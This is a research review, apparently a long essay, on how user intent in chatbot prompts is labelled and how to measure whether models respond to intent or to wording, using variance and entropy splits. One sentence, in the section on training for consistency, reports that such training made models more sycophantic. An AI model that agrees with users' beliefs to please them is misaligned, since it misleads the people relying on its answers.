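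Three people and three models from different companies applied these rules to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The people disagreed with each other about whether a conversation showed an intent to commit a non-violent crime in 30.1% of cases, while the models disagreed in 8.4%. The gap between people and models was much smaller for harassment (4.3% against 3.8%) and hate speech (2.3% against 1.4%).

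Some of the annotators' difficulty came from the category system. Berlin and Swanda looked at the 91 cases where most annotators disagreed with most models. Annotators had often put a conversation in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without also marking it as non-violent crime. They had also flagged things that merely sounded bad, such as a death threat with no identifiable target. The models answered a separate yes-or-no question for each category, so they couldn't make the first mistake. Annotators might do better if they were also asked about each category separately.

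Agreement between models doesn't show that their labels are right about the users. Suppose 1,000 people send an identical question, 700 for an innocent purpose and 300 for a criminal one. Three models that always answer "innocent" agree every time and are right 70% of the time. If 700 of the people had a criminal purpose instead, the models would still agree every time but would be right only 30% of the time.

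Suppose instead that three people guess independently, each saying "innocent" 70% of the time. In the original group, they are unanimous on only 37% of the questions, and each of them is right 58% of the time. The models do better on both measures, but their unanimous votes don't show anyone using the labels that the wording leaves the intent unclear, as the people's split votes do.

Berlin and Swanda used models from different companies because models from one family share biases. That helps, although different companies also train on much of the same text. They also report that labels based on the full documents came closer to an expert's rulings than those based on shorter definitions. This is decent evidence that the models apply the rules correctly. But the expert also had only the conversations to judge from, and a rule can only separate users whose text differs. If fiction without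 a real target doesn't count as harassment, a novelist and someone rehearsing a real threat get the same label as long as they write the same thing.

The wording of a labeling rule can affect the labels more than the choice of who applies it. When GPT-5.4 labeled conversations using several definitions of non-violent crime, the resulting labels differed from one another on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations.

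### Sorting what people send to ChatGPT

The most widely cited counts of what people want from a chatbot come from labels assigned by a model. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated pipeline, designed to protect users' privacy, to classify messages from a representative sample of conversations. One of their classifiers sorts messages into Asking (seeking information or advice), Doing (having ChatGPT perform a task) and Expressing (neither). *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reproduces the classifier's instructions.

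According to a newsletter critique, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, human annotators checked these classifiers on 149 conversations and often disagreed. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat over-represents heavy, skilled users, so a classifier that does well on it may do worse on conversations with ordinary users.

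Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) checked their own version of the classifier in a different paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*. From 202,590 conversations by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, they compared the classifier with human labels on 194, after dropping ambiguous cases. It did fairly well on Asking, with an F1 of 0.84, and on Doing, with 0.77. It did worse on Expressing. It found 78% of the conversations that people had labelled Expressing, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled Expressing had the same human label.

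This affects one of the paper's main findings, that Expressing grew over three years from a few percent of conversations to a fifth or more in every country. If the error rates from the check applied to all the data, a measured share of 20% would mean a true share of about 20 × 0.35 / 0.78, or 9%. This correction is rough, because the 35% depends on how common Expressing was in the sample. Some of the growth is probably real. When the measured share was a few percent, false alarms were at most a few percent of all conversations, so a constant rate of false alarms could not have produced the whole rise. But the classifier may have made more mistakes as people's conversations changed.

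Another of the ChatGPT classifiers decides whether a message is part of someone's work. Its instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. These are sensible guesses, but someone could be rewriting the complaint for a friend, and a beautician could be asking about ice for a client. The request often doesn't show whether it is for work. Chatterji and colleagues report that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of usage. A moderate error rate would probably not reverse a trend that large, but the exact shares depend on thousands of guesses that nobody checked with the users.

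### Asking the person who searched

Search engine companies have had more practice at getting labels from the people who had the need. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe how Microsoft's search engine Bing chose a model to do its labelling, a practice it began in late 2022. It worked as follows:

1. Employees, contractors and members of the public gave feedback on their own searches, at or near the time they needed the answer. The records include the query, a description of the need and at least two results that the searcher tagged as good, neutral or bad.
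2. Bing turned these into about 2.5 million pairs, each with one result that the searcher preferred to the other.
3. The team tried out models and instructions on the pairs, and kept the combination that most often gave the preferred result a higher score.
4. That combination then labelled results for other searches. Every week, trained assessors relabelled a sample to catch any change in its behaviour.

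Bing's best crowd workers predicted searchers' preferences 19% more accurately than typical crowd workers did, its employees 24% and the chosen model 28%. The model also cost about a twentieth as much as the typical crowd workers. Thomas and colleagues could make this comparison only because they had the searchers' own judgments. They note that labels from outsiders alone would have let them find disagreements but not resolve them.

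First-party labels also expose mistakes that outsiders share. Some people type a company's name to reach its website. If crowd workers don't realise this, they will rate the website too low, and hiring more of them will only add labels with the same mistake.

Bing's searchers only had to say which result was better, not put their intent into a category. That question is close to the satisfaction test and much easier to answer. But a preference between two web pages may not show why the searcher preferred one. The records also included descriptions of what the searcher needed, and Thomas and colleagues expect the model to be less accurate on everyday queries that lack them.

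The model's instructions mattered a great deal. In a separate test using TREC topics, Thomas and colleagues reworded part of one instruction 42 times. Kappa between the model's labels and those of the people who had devised the topics ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they couldn't tell from reading the versions which would do best. Anyone who picks a model labeller without some true labels to test it on may unknowingly get one of the bad versions.

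Chatbot researchers rarely have anything like Bing's records. Even Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who recruited participants and paid them for their chat histories, otherwise collected only age and gender and used classifiers to identify the purposes of the conversations. That is understandable, since the average participant had 162 conversations, some of them three years old, and few people could say what they had wanted from each.

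Conversations do contain some first-party evidence of intent, because users complain. Baumann and colleagues estimate that users of coding agents push back in 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. When a user writes "No, I meant the other file", they give direct evidence about what their previous prompt meant. Pushback is also easy to recognise. Two annotators agreed on whether a message was pushback in 85 of 90 cases, compared with 68 of 90 for the purpose of a prompt.

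Researchers could use such corrections to find wrong labels, but the lack of a correction doesn't confirm that a label is right, because a user who says nothing may be satisfied or may have given up. A user can also correct the system after changing their mind, even though the label was right when they wrote the prompt.

### What people can and can't report about their purposes

Asking users assumes that they know what they want well enough to say it. Librarians have long had reasons to doubt this. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, described four levels in the forming of a question:

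- **Visceral:** a need that the person feels but hasn't put into words, such as a vague unease about money in old age.
- **Conscious:** a rambling description in the person's mind ("I ought to understand my pension").
- **Formalised:** a clear statement of the question ("How much will I get if I retire at 62?").
- **Compromised:** what the person actually puts to the library, shaped by what they think it can deliver ("Do you have any books on pensions?").

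A prompt is at the compromised level, and a user who explains it will probably give something like the formalised version. That is usually a better label than an annotator could write, but it may still miss the user's original unease. A user who is still at the conscious level has no formalised question to report.

The information scientist Nicholas Belkin took this further around 1980 with what he called anomalous states of knowledge. People look for information because something is missing from what they know, so they often can't specify what would fill the gap. Someone with a new diagnosis who types "what should I be asking my doctor?" can't describe a good answer in advance, but may well recognise one. This is a reason to collect verdicts on answers, as Bing did, as well as statements of purpose. However, the answer may have changed what the person wants by the time they judge it.

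People can also be wrong about why they did something. In an experiment from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect.

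Nisbett and Wilson's argument weakens intent labels less than it seems to, because it concerns the causes of behaviour, and they accepted that people know their own plans better than observers do. A traveller who says "I wanted the quickest route" is reporting a plan, but one who explains why they typed in capitals, or why they asked a chatbot instead of the person at the desk, is giving a theory about causes and may well be wrong. Self-reports should therefore be most reliable about the request and the first one or two "why?" questions after it.

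They don't help with people who have reasons to lie, such as the pursuer. Other users conceal things for less sinister reasons. An employee may not be supposed to use a chatbot at work, or someone may ask about an embarrassing illness on behalf of "a friend". Studies that rely on volunteers miss many of these people, because someone with a secret in their chat history is unlikely to donate it. First-party labels are therefore scarcest and least trustworthy for risky requests, where a wrong guess about purpose does the most harm.

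Privacy also limits what honest users share. A question about divorce law is fairly anonymous, but less so with a note that the user plans to leave their husband in March. Companies that hold such records usually can't publish them. Hicke and Tomlinson couldn't release their Copilot conversations, so they repeated the analysis on WildChat to give other researchers something to check, though they considered it unrepresentative.

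### When the purpose is hidden, multiple or unsettled

A user may have had a purpose that nobody else knows, several purposes at once, or no settled purpose. Each of these can make annotators disagree, but they call for different remedies.

If a user has a purpose that the prompt doesn't reveal, the best way to learn it is to ask while the user still remembers. An airport could ask one in every 200 users of its chatbot what they are trying to do, right after their first message. With 400 answers, it could estimate the share of users who want directions, accurate to within about five percentage points, provided that the people who answer are like those who don't. It could also measure how often annotators guess wrong. The question should allow the answers "more than one thing", "not sure yet" and "I'd rather not say", or some people will have to give a false answer.

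When people would lie about their purpose, a tester can assign purposes in advance. The tester might tell 100 volunteers that they are late for a flight and another 100 that they are following someone who doesn't want to see them, then have all 200 ask the chatbot for help. Every prompt then has a known label. If annotators identify the assigned purpose correctly no more than half the time, nobody should trust their labels for real travellers' aims. Search researchers use a milder version of this method when they give crowd workers backstories.

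The stripped-down queries in VagueBench also have known labels, and Zhang and colleagues got them without recruiting anyone. However, the complete versions came from people who chose to spell everything out, and people who really write short prompts may want different things. Assigned purposes have a similar weakness. Researchers can use them to measure how well a labeller does when the truth is known, but not how common each purpose is among real users. Volunteers who play a pursuer also may not write as a real one would.

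Prompts often have more than one purpose. In VagueBench, 31% of the complete queries contain more than one intent. Baumann and colleagues told their model to choose a single label and prioritize the main action. One annotator might reasonably label "fix this test and explain why it broke" as debugging and another as understanding. Kappa would count this as a disagreement even though both labels are right.

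The remedy is to keep all the labels instead of picking one, and to record whether they are alternatives or goals that a user has at the same time. Suppose ten annotators read "Terminal B?" and five write "directions" while five write "food". Perhaps each user wants one or the other and the annotators can't tell which. Or perhaps most users want both, and each annotator wrote down whichever came to mind. A record of "50% directions, 50% food" is consistent with both cases, but a chatbot should ask which one the user wants in the first case and cover both in the second. Asking annotators about each purpose separately ("How likely is it that this user wants directions?") would distinguish the two cases. The answers would be around 50% for each purpose if they are alternatives, and close to 100% for each if users want both.

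Keeping the spread of labels also helps when annotators are unsure. Ferrao and colleagues collected four grades of harm but trained their classifiers on two, so a prompt that a student labeled "uncertain harmful" counted the same as one labeled "completely harmful". They suggest preserving the uncertainty in future training. A developer could then have a chatbot decline clearly harmful prompts and give careful, partial answers to doubtful ones.

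If the user hasn't settled on a purpose, no label that names one is true. Hicke and Tomlinson found that many of the WildChat conversations their model had marked as incomplete had no concrete task. The user might have written only "Hi". If asking the user about their purpose creates one, a chatbot can use the answer to help them, but the answer would mislead a researcher who wants to know what the first message was for.

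A tester who needs same-purpose pairs can avoid the problem by assigning purposes to the writers or leaving these prompts out. Someone labelling real logs needs a "none yet" category and a new label for each turn. Baumann and colleagues found that in about 5% to 8% of sessions, depending on how people were using the agent, the user changed the goal partway through. If a conversation opens with "Hi" and turns to a cover letter three messages later, the opening message should stay labelled "none yet", because the user may have thought of the letter only after the chatbot replied.

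## Measuring whether a model follows purpose or wording

A tester who has prompts with intent labels they trust can send each prompt to a model many times and see what makes the answers change. Kunievsky and Evans score a model on their conditions of consistency and sensitivity by splitting the variance of its answers into a share due to intent, a share due to wording and a remainder.

### Splitting the variance

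Suppose each answer contains a number, *Y*. Let *I* be the intent and *P* the prompt. The law of total variance says that the variance of a set of numbers equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Grouping the answers by intent gives

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(E[Y \mid I]) + E[\text{Var}(Y \mid I)]$$

Several prompts express each intent, so the same law splits the last term again:

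$$E[\text{Var}(Y \mid I)] = E[\text{Var}(E[Y \mid P] \mid I)] + E[\text{Var}(Y \mid P)]$$

Dividing everything by $\text{Var}(Y)$ leaves three shares that add up to 1:

- Intent sensitivity, $\text{IS} = \text{Var}(E[Y \mid I]) / \text{Var}(Y)$, is the share that comes from changes of intent.
- Articulation sensitivity, $\text{AS} = E[\text{Var}(E[Y \mid P] \mid I)] / \text{Var}(Y)$, is the share that comes from rewording the same intent.
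- Residual uncertainty, $\text{MU} = E[\text{Var}(Y \mid P)] / \text{Var}(Y)$, is the share that remains when the model answers one prompt repeatedly. It includes random sampling, the model's own uncertainty and any openness in the question.

Kunievsky and Evans also write AS and MU as the averages of $R^2$ and $1 - R^2$, where $R^2$ is the proportion of variance that wording explains within an intent. Defined this way, AS and MU would add up to 1 before IS is included, so the formulas above are the ones to use.

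Two summary figures follow. The meaningful variability share, MVS = IS/(IS + AS), ignores the random part and asks how much of the rest comes from intent. The Intent Comprehension Index, ICI, is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS. Because the three shares add up to 1, it simplifies:

$$\text{ICI} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{MVS} \cdot \text{IS}}{\text{MVS} + \text{IS}} = \frac{\text{IS}}{\text{IS} + \text{AS} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{MU}}$$

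The simpler form shows that the index penalises variation from wording twice as heavily as random variation.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a model estimates how many minutes it takes to get from an airport to the city centre by train and by bus, with each question worded two ways. Its answers average 30 and 34 for the two train wordings, and 58 and 66 for the two bus wordings. Repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 16.

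The averages are 32 for the train, 62 for the bus and 47 overall. Each intent is 15 minutes from the overall average, so the variance from intent is 15², or 225. The train wordings are each 2 minutes from their average and the bus wordings are each 4 minutes from theirs, which gives variances of 4 and 16, or 10 on average. The total is 225 + 10 + 16 = 251.

Suppose the last wording accidentally changes the question to one about the bus "in the rush hour". The model reasonably gives an average of 90 minutes instead of 66.

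| | Faithful wordings | One drifted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from intent | 225 | 441 |
| Variance from wording | 10 | 130 |
| Variance within prompts | 16 | 16 |
| IS | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| AS | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| MU | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| MVS | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| ICI | 0.93 | 0.76 |

The model did nothing wrong, but its AS rose more than fivefold because the tester gave a new question an old label.

The scores also depend on how different the intents are. If the tester had compared the train with an express bus, and the bus wordings had averaged 38 and 46, rewording would have changed the answers as much as before. But the variance from intent would have been only 25, and ICI would have been 0.58. Two models' scores can therefore be compared only if both models were tested on the same set of questions.

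With real data, the tester has to estimate each average from a limited number of answers. If a prompt gets 25 answers with a variance of 16, chance moves its average by an amount with a variance of 16/25, or 0.64. With only two answers the figure would be 8, nearly as large as the true variance from wording. Treating the observed averages as exact would count this noise as sensitivity to intent and wording. Kunievsky and Evans reduce the problem by fitting a random-effects model:

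$$y_{ipk} = \mu + u_i + v_{ip} + \varepsilon_{ipk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is the effect of intent *i*, $v_{ip}$ is the effect of wording *p* within that intent, and $\varepsilon_{ipk}$ is the remaining variation in answer *k*. The shares come from the estimated variances of the last three terms.

### What five older models did

Kunievsky and Evans applied this to the estimation questions they had reworded by translation. They tested five models, all old by late 2026: three Llama models from Meta, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Gemma 3 models from Google, with 12 and 27 billion.

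Changes in intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two small Llama models' answers and about 50% in the three larger models' answers. Most of the variation in the small models' answers was random. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama estimated how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge per hour, it gave nearly the same spread of answers for mornings, evenings and weekends (IS 0.03, AS 0.04, MU 0.93). The 70-billion-parameter Llama did much better on another question, as its answers about daily waiting times differed clearly between public transport, parcel deliveries and medical appointments (IS 0.76, AS 0.14, MU 0.09).

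The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, and the small ones had a higher MVS. This doesn't mean the small models understood people better, because answers that hardly depend on the prompt can't depend much on its wording either. ICI was higher for the larger models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama was only modestly ahead of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

The largest Llama had the highest IS on health and transport, and the largest Gemma had the highest on logistics, personal finance and social planning. Wording mattered most in social planning. One model was asked how many hours a month a city's planning department spends coordinating events. It answered around 40 for some wordings and mostly above 100 for others, with an AS of 0.69.

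The exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern. Reducing the number of answers per prompt from 25 to 5 barely changed the averages across models, which stayed near 0.39 for IS and 0.16 for AS. But another robustness check gives an average AS of 0.27 for what appears to be the same statistical model with normally distributed errors. The results also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The main results use a temperature of 1, and lower temperatures reduced MU most in the small models, so some of the gap in IS between small and large models reflects that setting.

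### Loan decisions and other categories

Variance makes no sense for answers such as "Paris", "Rome" and "Oslo", because any numbers assigned to them would be arbitrary. For categories, Kunievsky and Evans use Shannon entropy, *H*, which measures how hard an answer is to predict. It is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 bit if two answers are equally common. The split has the same structure as before:

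$$H(Y) = \underbrace{H(Y) - H(Y \mid I)}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{H(Y \mid I) - H(Y \mid P)}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{H(Y \mid P)}_{\text{residual}}$$

The intent term is how much easier the answer is to predict once we know the intent, and the wording term is how much easier it becomes once we also know the exact prompt. Dividing each term by $H(Y)$ gives its share of the answer's total entropy.

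Suppose a bank asks a model whether to approve two loan applicants and words its instructions in two ways. The model always approves Ana. It never approves Ben under one wording and approves him half the time under the other. The entropy of the model's decision is 0.95 bits overall, 0.41 given the applicant, and 0.25 given the full prompt, which includes both the applicant and the wording. So about 57% of the entropy comes from the applicant, 16% from the wording and 26% from chance. If we code approval as 1 and rejection as 0 and use variance instead of entropy, the split is similar, at 60%, 13% and 27%.

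Kunievsky and Evans ran a larger version with the same five models, using 12 invented applicants, ten wordings of the bank's instructions and 25 answers per prompt. The models gave either an approve-or-reject decision or a risk rating from 1 to 5. The small Llama models' answers were again mostly random, while the Gemma models' decisions depended mainly on the applicant. The 70-billion-parameter Llama also distinguished between applicants well, but the wording noticeably affected its decisions and could determine whether it approved an applicant near the cut-off.

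These results need a correction that the numerical ones received. Kunievsky and Evans calculate entropy directly from the observed frequencies, so chance differences in the answers to the ten wordings look like sensitivity to wording. With 25 answers per prompt, this could add a few percentage points to AS, and more for the five-point ratings than for approvals. A tester can estimate the error by shuffling the answers among the wordings for each applicant and recalculating AS. Entropy also ignores order, so a risk rating that moves from 3 to 4 counts as much as one that moves from 1 to 5.

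### Tests on newer models

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) applies the variance split to political opinions. Four models rated their agreement with 239 policy statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers then rewrote the statements in several ways, such as changing active sentences to passive ones or starting them with "It is". The table shows how much variance came from each kind of rewrite, with its share of the total calculated from the published figures.

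| Model | Passive: variance | Passive: share | "It is": variance | "It is": share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.62 | 21% | 0.76 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.19 | 12% | 0.42 | 24% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.23 | 18% | 0.40 | 29% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.08 | 12% | 0.18 | 25% |

The larger model in each family was less sensitive to wording as measured by raw variance, the opposite of what Kunievsky and Evans found. But the larger models also gave more similar ratings to different statements, often near the neutral midpoint, and the "It is" rewrites accounted for about the same share of the total variance regardless of size. Some of that effect may be legitimate, because "It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request" suggests a contrast with some other document, and a reader might agree with it less readily than with the plain version.

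In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 open models and also found that larger ones were less sensitive. *RoParQ* (2025) found that consistency across paraphrases typically rises with model size, though gaps remain. Kunievsky and Evans's experiment may have produced a different result because it used open-ended questions, to which the smallest models gave almost random answers.

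*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested open models and stronger commercial models on altered questions from eight benchmarks. The changes included adding typos, quotation marks or irrelevant personal details, and having GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. Changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in whether answers were correct in most of the open models, and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The study ran each prompt only once, so these figures include some random variation. It also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. As of late 2026, stronger models have replaced both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

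A high share of variance from wording doesn't necessarily mean a model is unusually fragile. Suppose a strong model always gets 90 of 100 questions right and gets the other ten right under half the wordings. A weak model always gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and is equally unstable on the last ten. Wording accounts for 53% of the variance in the strong model's results but only 10% in the weak one's, because the strong model has no questions it always gets wrong. Romanou and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks that have become easy for current models.

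The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points, much less than the 6.5 points it lost to the worst change to spelling, spacing or individual words. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which lost 5.7 and 9.3 points respectively. Paraphrasing by GPT-4o may also have tidied up the questions and made them easier.

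### Is the sensitivity real?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. The study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. For the open models' multiple-choice answers, the usual scoring program checks which of the listed options the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text, rather than scoring a written reply. A model that was about to write "The correct option is B" can therefore get the wrong score.

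With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged the full replies, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't be that far apart, so 0.017 is more likely. Careful rule-based scoring of mathematics answers also produced stable results, which suggests that the instability comes from rigid scoring rather than the lack of a language model as judge.

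A large swing in a benchmark score may be weak evidence about the model. But a stable average can hide many changes in individual answers. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under each of two wordings, as many as 40 answers may be right under one wording and wrong under the other. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain this.

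In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) finds the same thing in four other models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the combination of wording and example, and a single template was rarely the best or worst for all examples. A user who asks one question doesn't benefit if the same wording would have helped with someone else's.

Whether a scoring rule is too rigid also depends on what the user asked for. Maiti and Chowdhury had eight small models sort news stories into categories and return the result in JSON, a format that other programs can read. One Qwen model produced readable JSON 98.6% of the time with the original instructions and 31.2% of the time with one of the paraphrases, though it usually chose the same category either way. Someone reading the replies might not mind, but the model failed to follow the request, and a program that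 needs JSON would fail on about two thirds of the replies to that paraphrase.

The method used to measure a preference can affect the result more than the choice of model does. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared five ways of measuring five models' preferences among 15 outcomes. The measuring method's effect on the scores for particular outcomes accounted for 29.7% of the variance, while stable differences between the models' preferences accounted for 2.7%.

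### What the variance split can miss

A high ICI doesn't mean that the answers are right. If the model in the airport example added an hour to every answer, its scores would stay the same. Kunievsky and Evans intend their measure to complement accuracy. They also suggest splitting the variance in correctness to see whether errors come from particular intents or wordings. That split is undefined for a model that is always right or always wrong, because its correctness doesn't vary.

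Wording can be evidence about something that ought to affect the answer, so AS should not always be zero, although Kunievsky and Evans say that it ideally would be. Suppose a walk to Terminal B takes 10 minutes for an adult alone and 20 with a small child. Of the people who ask "How long will it take me to walk there?", 10% have a small child with them, compared with 40% of those who ask "How long will it take us?" The best single estimates are 11 minutes and 14 minutes, so a perfect reader would answer the two questions differently, even though both people want to know how long their walk will take.

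Kunievsky and Evans's filter would reject this pair because the speaker changes from "me" to "us". But it can't remove every clue of this kind, and real users won't avoid them. A tester has to decide which clues a model should be allowed to use. Using "us" to estimate a walking time seems reasonable, but giving someone a simpler answer because of their dialect may be the unfairness the tester is looking for. AS counts both as sensitivity to wording.

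Drift is a more serious problem for comparing models. Kunievsky and Evans accept that some of their paraphrases may have changed the intent, but argue that this is unlikely to explain differences between models because every model received the same prompts. This argument depends on all models reacting equally to the change. In the airport example, a model that takes "in the rush hour" into account answers 90 minutes and gets an ICI of 0.76. A model that misses those words and still answers 66 gets a better score, 0.93, even though it interpreted the prompt less accurately.

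Paraphrases that slightly change a prompt's meaning could explain part of the finding that larger models are more sensitive to wording, since larger models may respond to small changes that smaller ones miss. A tester can check this by recalculating the scores without any paraphrase whose equivalence a human rater doubted. Adding some paraphrases that deliberately change the meaning would also show which models respond to the difference.

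The split can also miss differences that users would notice, because it compares only average answers. For example, a model might always answer "50 minutes" to one wording, but give "20 minutes" half the time and "80 minutes" half the time for another. Both averages are 50, so AS is zero and the difference is counted in MU. A tester could instead measure the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the answers in one set would have to move, on average, to match the other set, and is 30 minutes in this example.

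Some differences disappear even earlier, because Kunievsky and Evans discarded replies without a definite number and asked again. If a model refuses to answer one wording four times out of five and always answers another, both can still produce identical sets of numbers, though a user who keeps getting refusals would not consider them equivalent.

### Training models to ignore wording

The most direct way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to train it on several phrasings of each request. In Sadrieh's comparison, this improved accuracy more than any other method. But different phrasings of the same example often push a model's parameters in opposite directions. This happened for 57% of the trainable parameters, and averaging the updates reduced their size by about a fifth.

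One of Sadrieh's solutions, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest updates, finds the direction in which most phrasings move each parameter, and averages only the updates in that direction. Together with a similar method, it nearly halved the variance on individual examples in models with all parameters trainable, with little loss of accuracy. Sadrieh also tested methods that explicitly reward a model for matching answers or internal representations, but their benefits did not carry over from the training tasks to the test tasks.

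Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, train models to handle difficult paraphrases without writing any. They repeatedly find a small change to the model's internal representation of a prompt that worsens its answers, then train the model to answer well despite that change. This raised the models' win rate on their worst-performing wordings by 0.5 to 4 percentage points. But nobody can read such a "paraphrase" to check whether it still has the same purpose.

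A model trained only for consistency can easily meet that goal in the wrong way, by giving everyone the same answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for much more consistency training, but to prevent this they combine it with a reward for matching correct answers or other outside standards. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user's beliefs.

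A good test of such training includes contrast pairs. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) trained a robot's control model on reworded instructions and then gave it wrong ones. The success rate with wrong instructions stayed between 2.4% and 2.8%, so the model's actions still depended on the instructions. An extra reward for consistency added no measurable benefit. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) trained a model that scores robots' performance to give similar scores across paraphrases. This reduced contradictions and errors, by about two thirds or more on two of the three sets of paraphrases. Having correct scores to learn from may have helped.

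### What to report with a score

ICI is not enough by itself. A model with an IS of 0.6, an AS of 0.2 and an MU of 0.2 has an ICI of 0.67, and so does a model with an IS of 0.5, no AS and an MU of 0.5. Rewording a question would change the first model's answers systematically, while the second model's would vary just as much if the user sent the same words twice. Anyone who publishes a score should also give:

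- every prompt with its intent label, the grain of the labels, and the raters' verdicts on the paraphrases
- the average answer and the number of refusals or unusable replies for each prompt
- IS, AS and MU, along with the raw variances behind them
- accuracy, where there is a right answer, and the share of individual questions on which rewording changes the result
- the scoring method, and the results under at least one other method
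- the scores without the paraphrases that any rater doubted
- the model version, the temperature and the number of answers per prompt
- confidence intervals that allow for the choice of intents and wordings as well as for random variation in the answers
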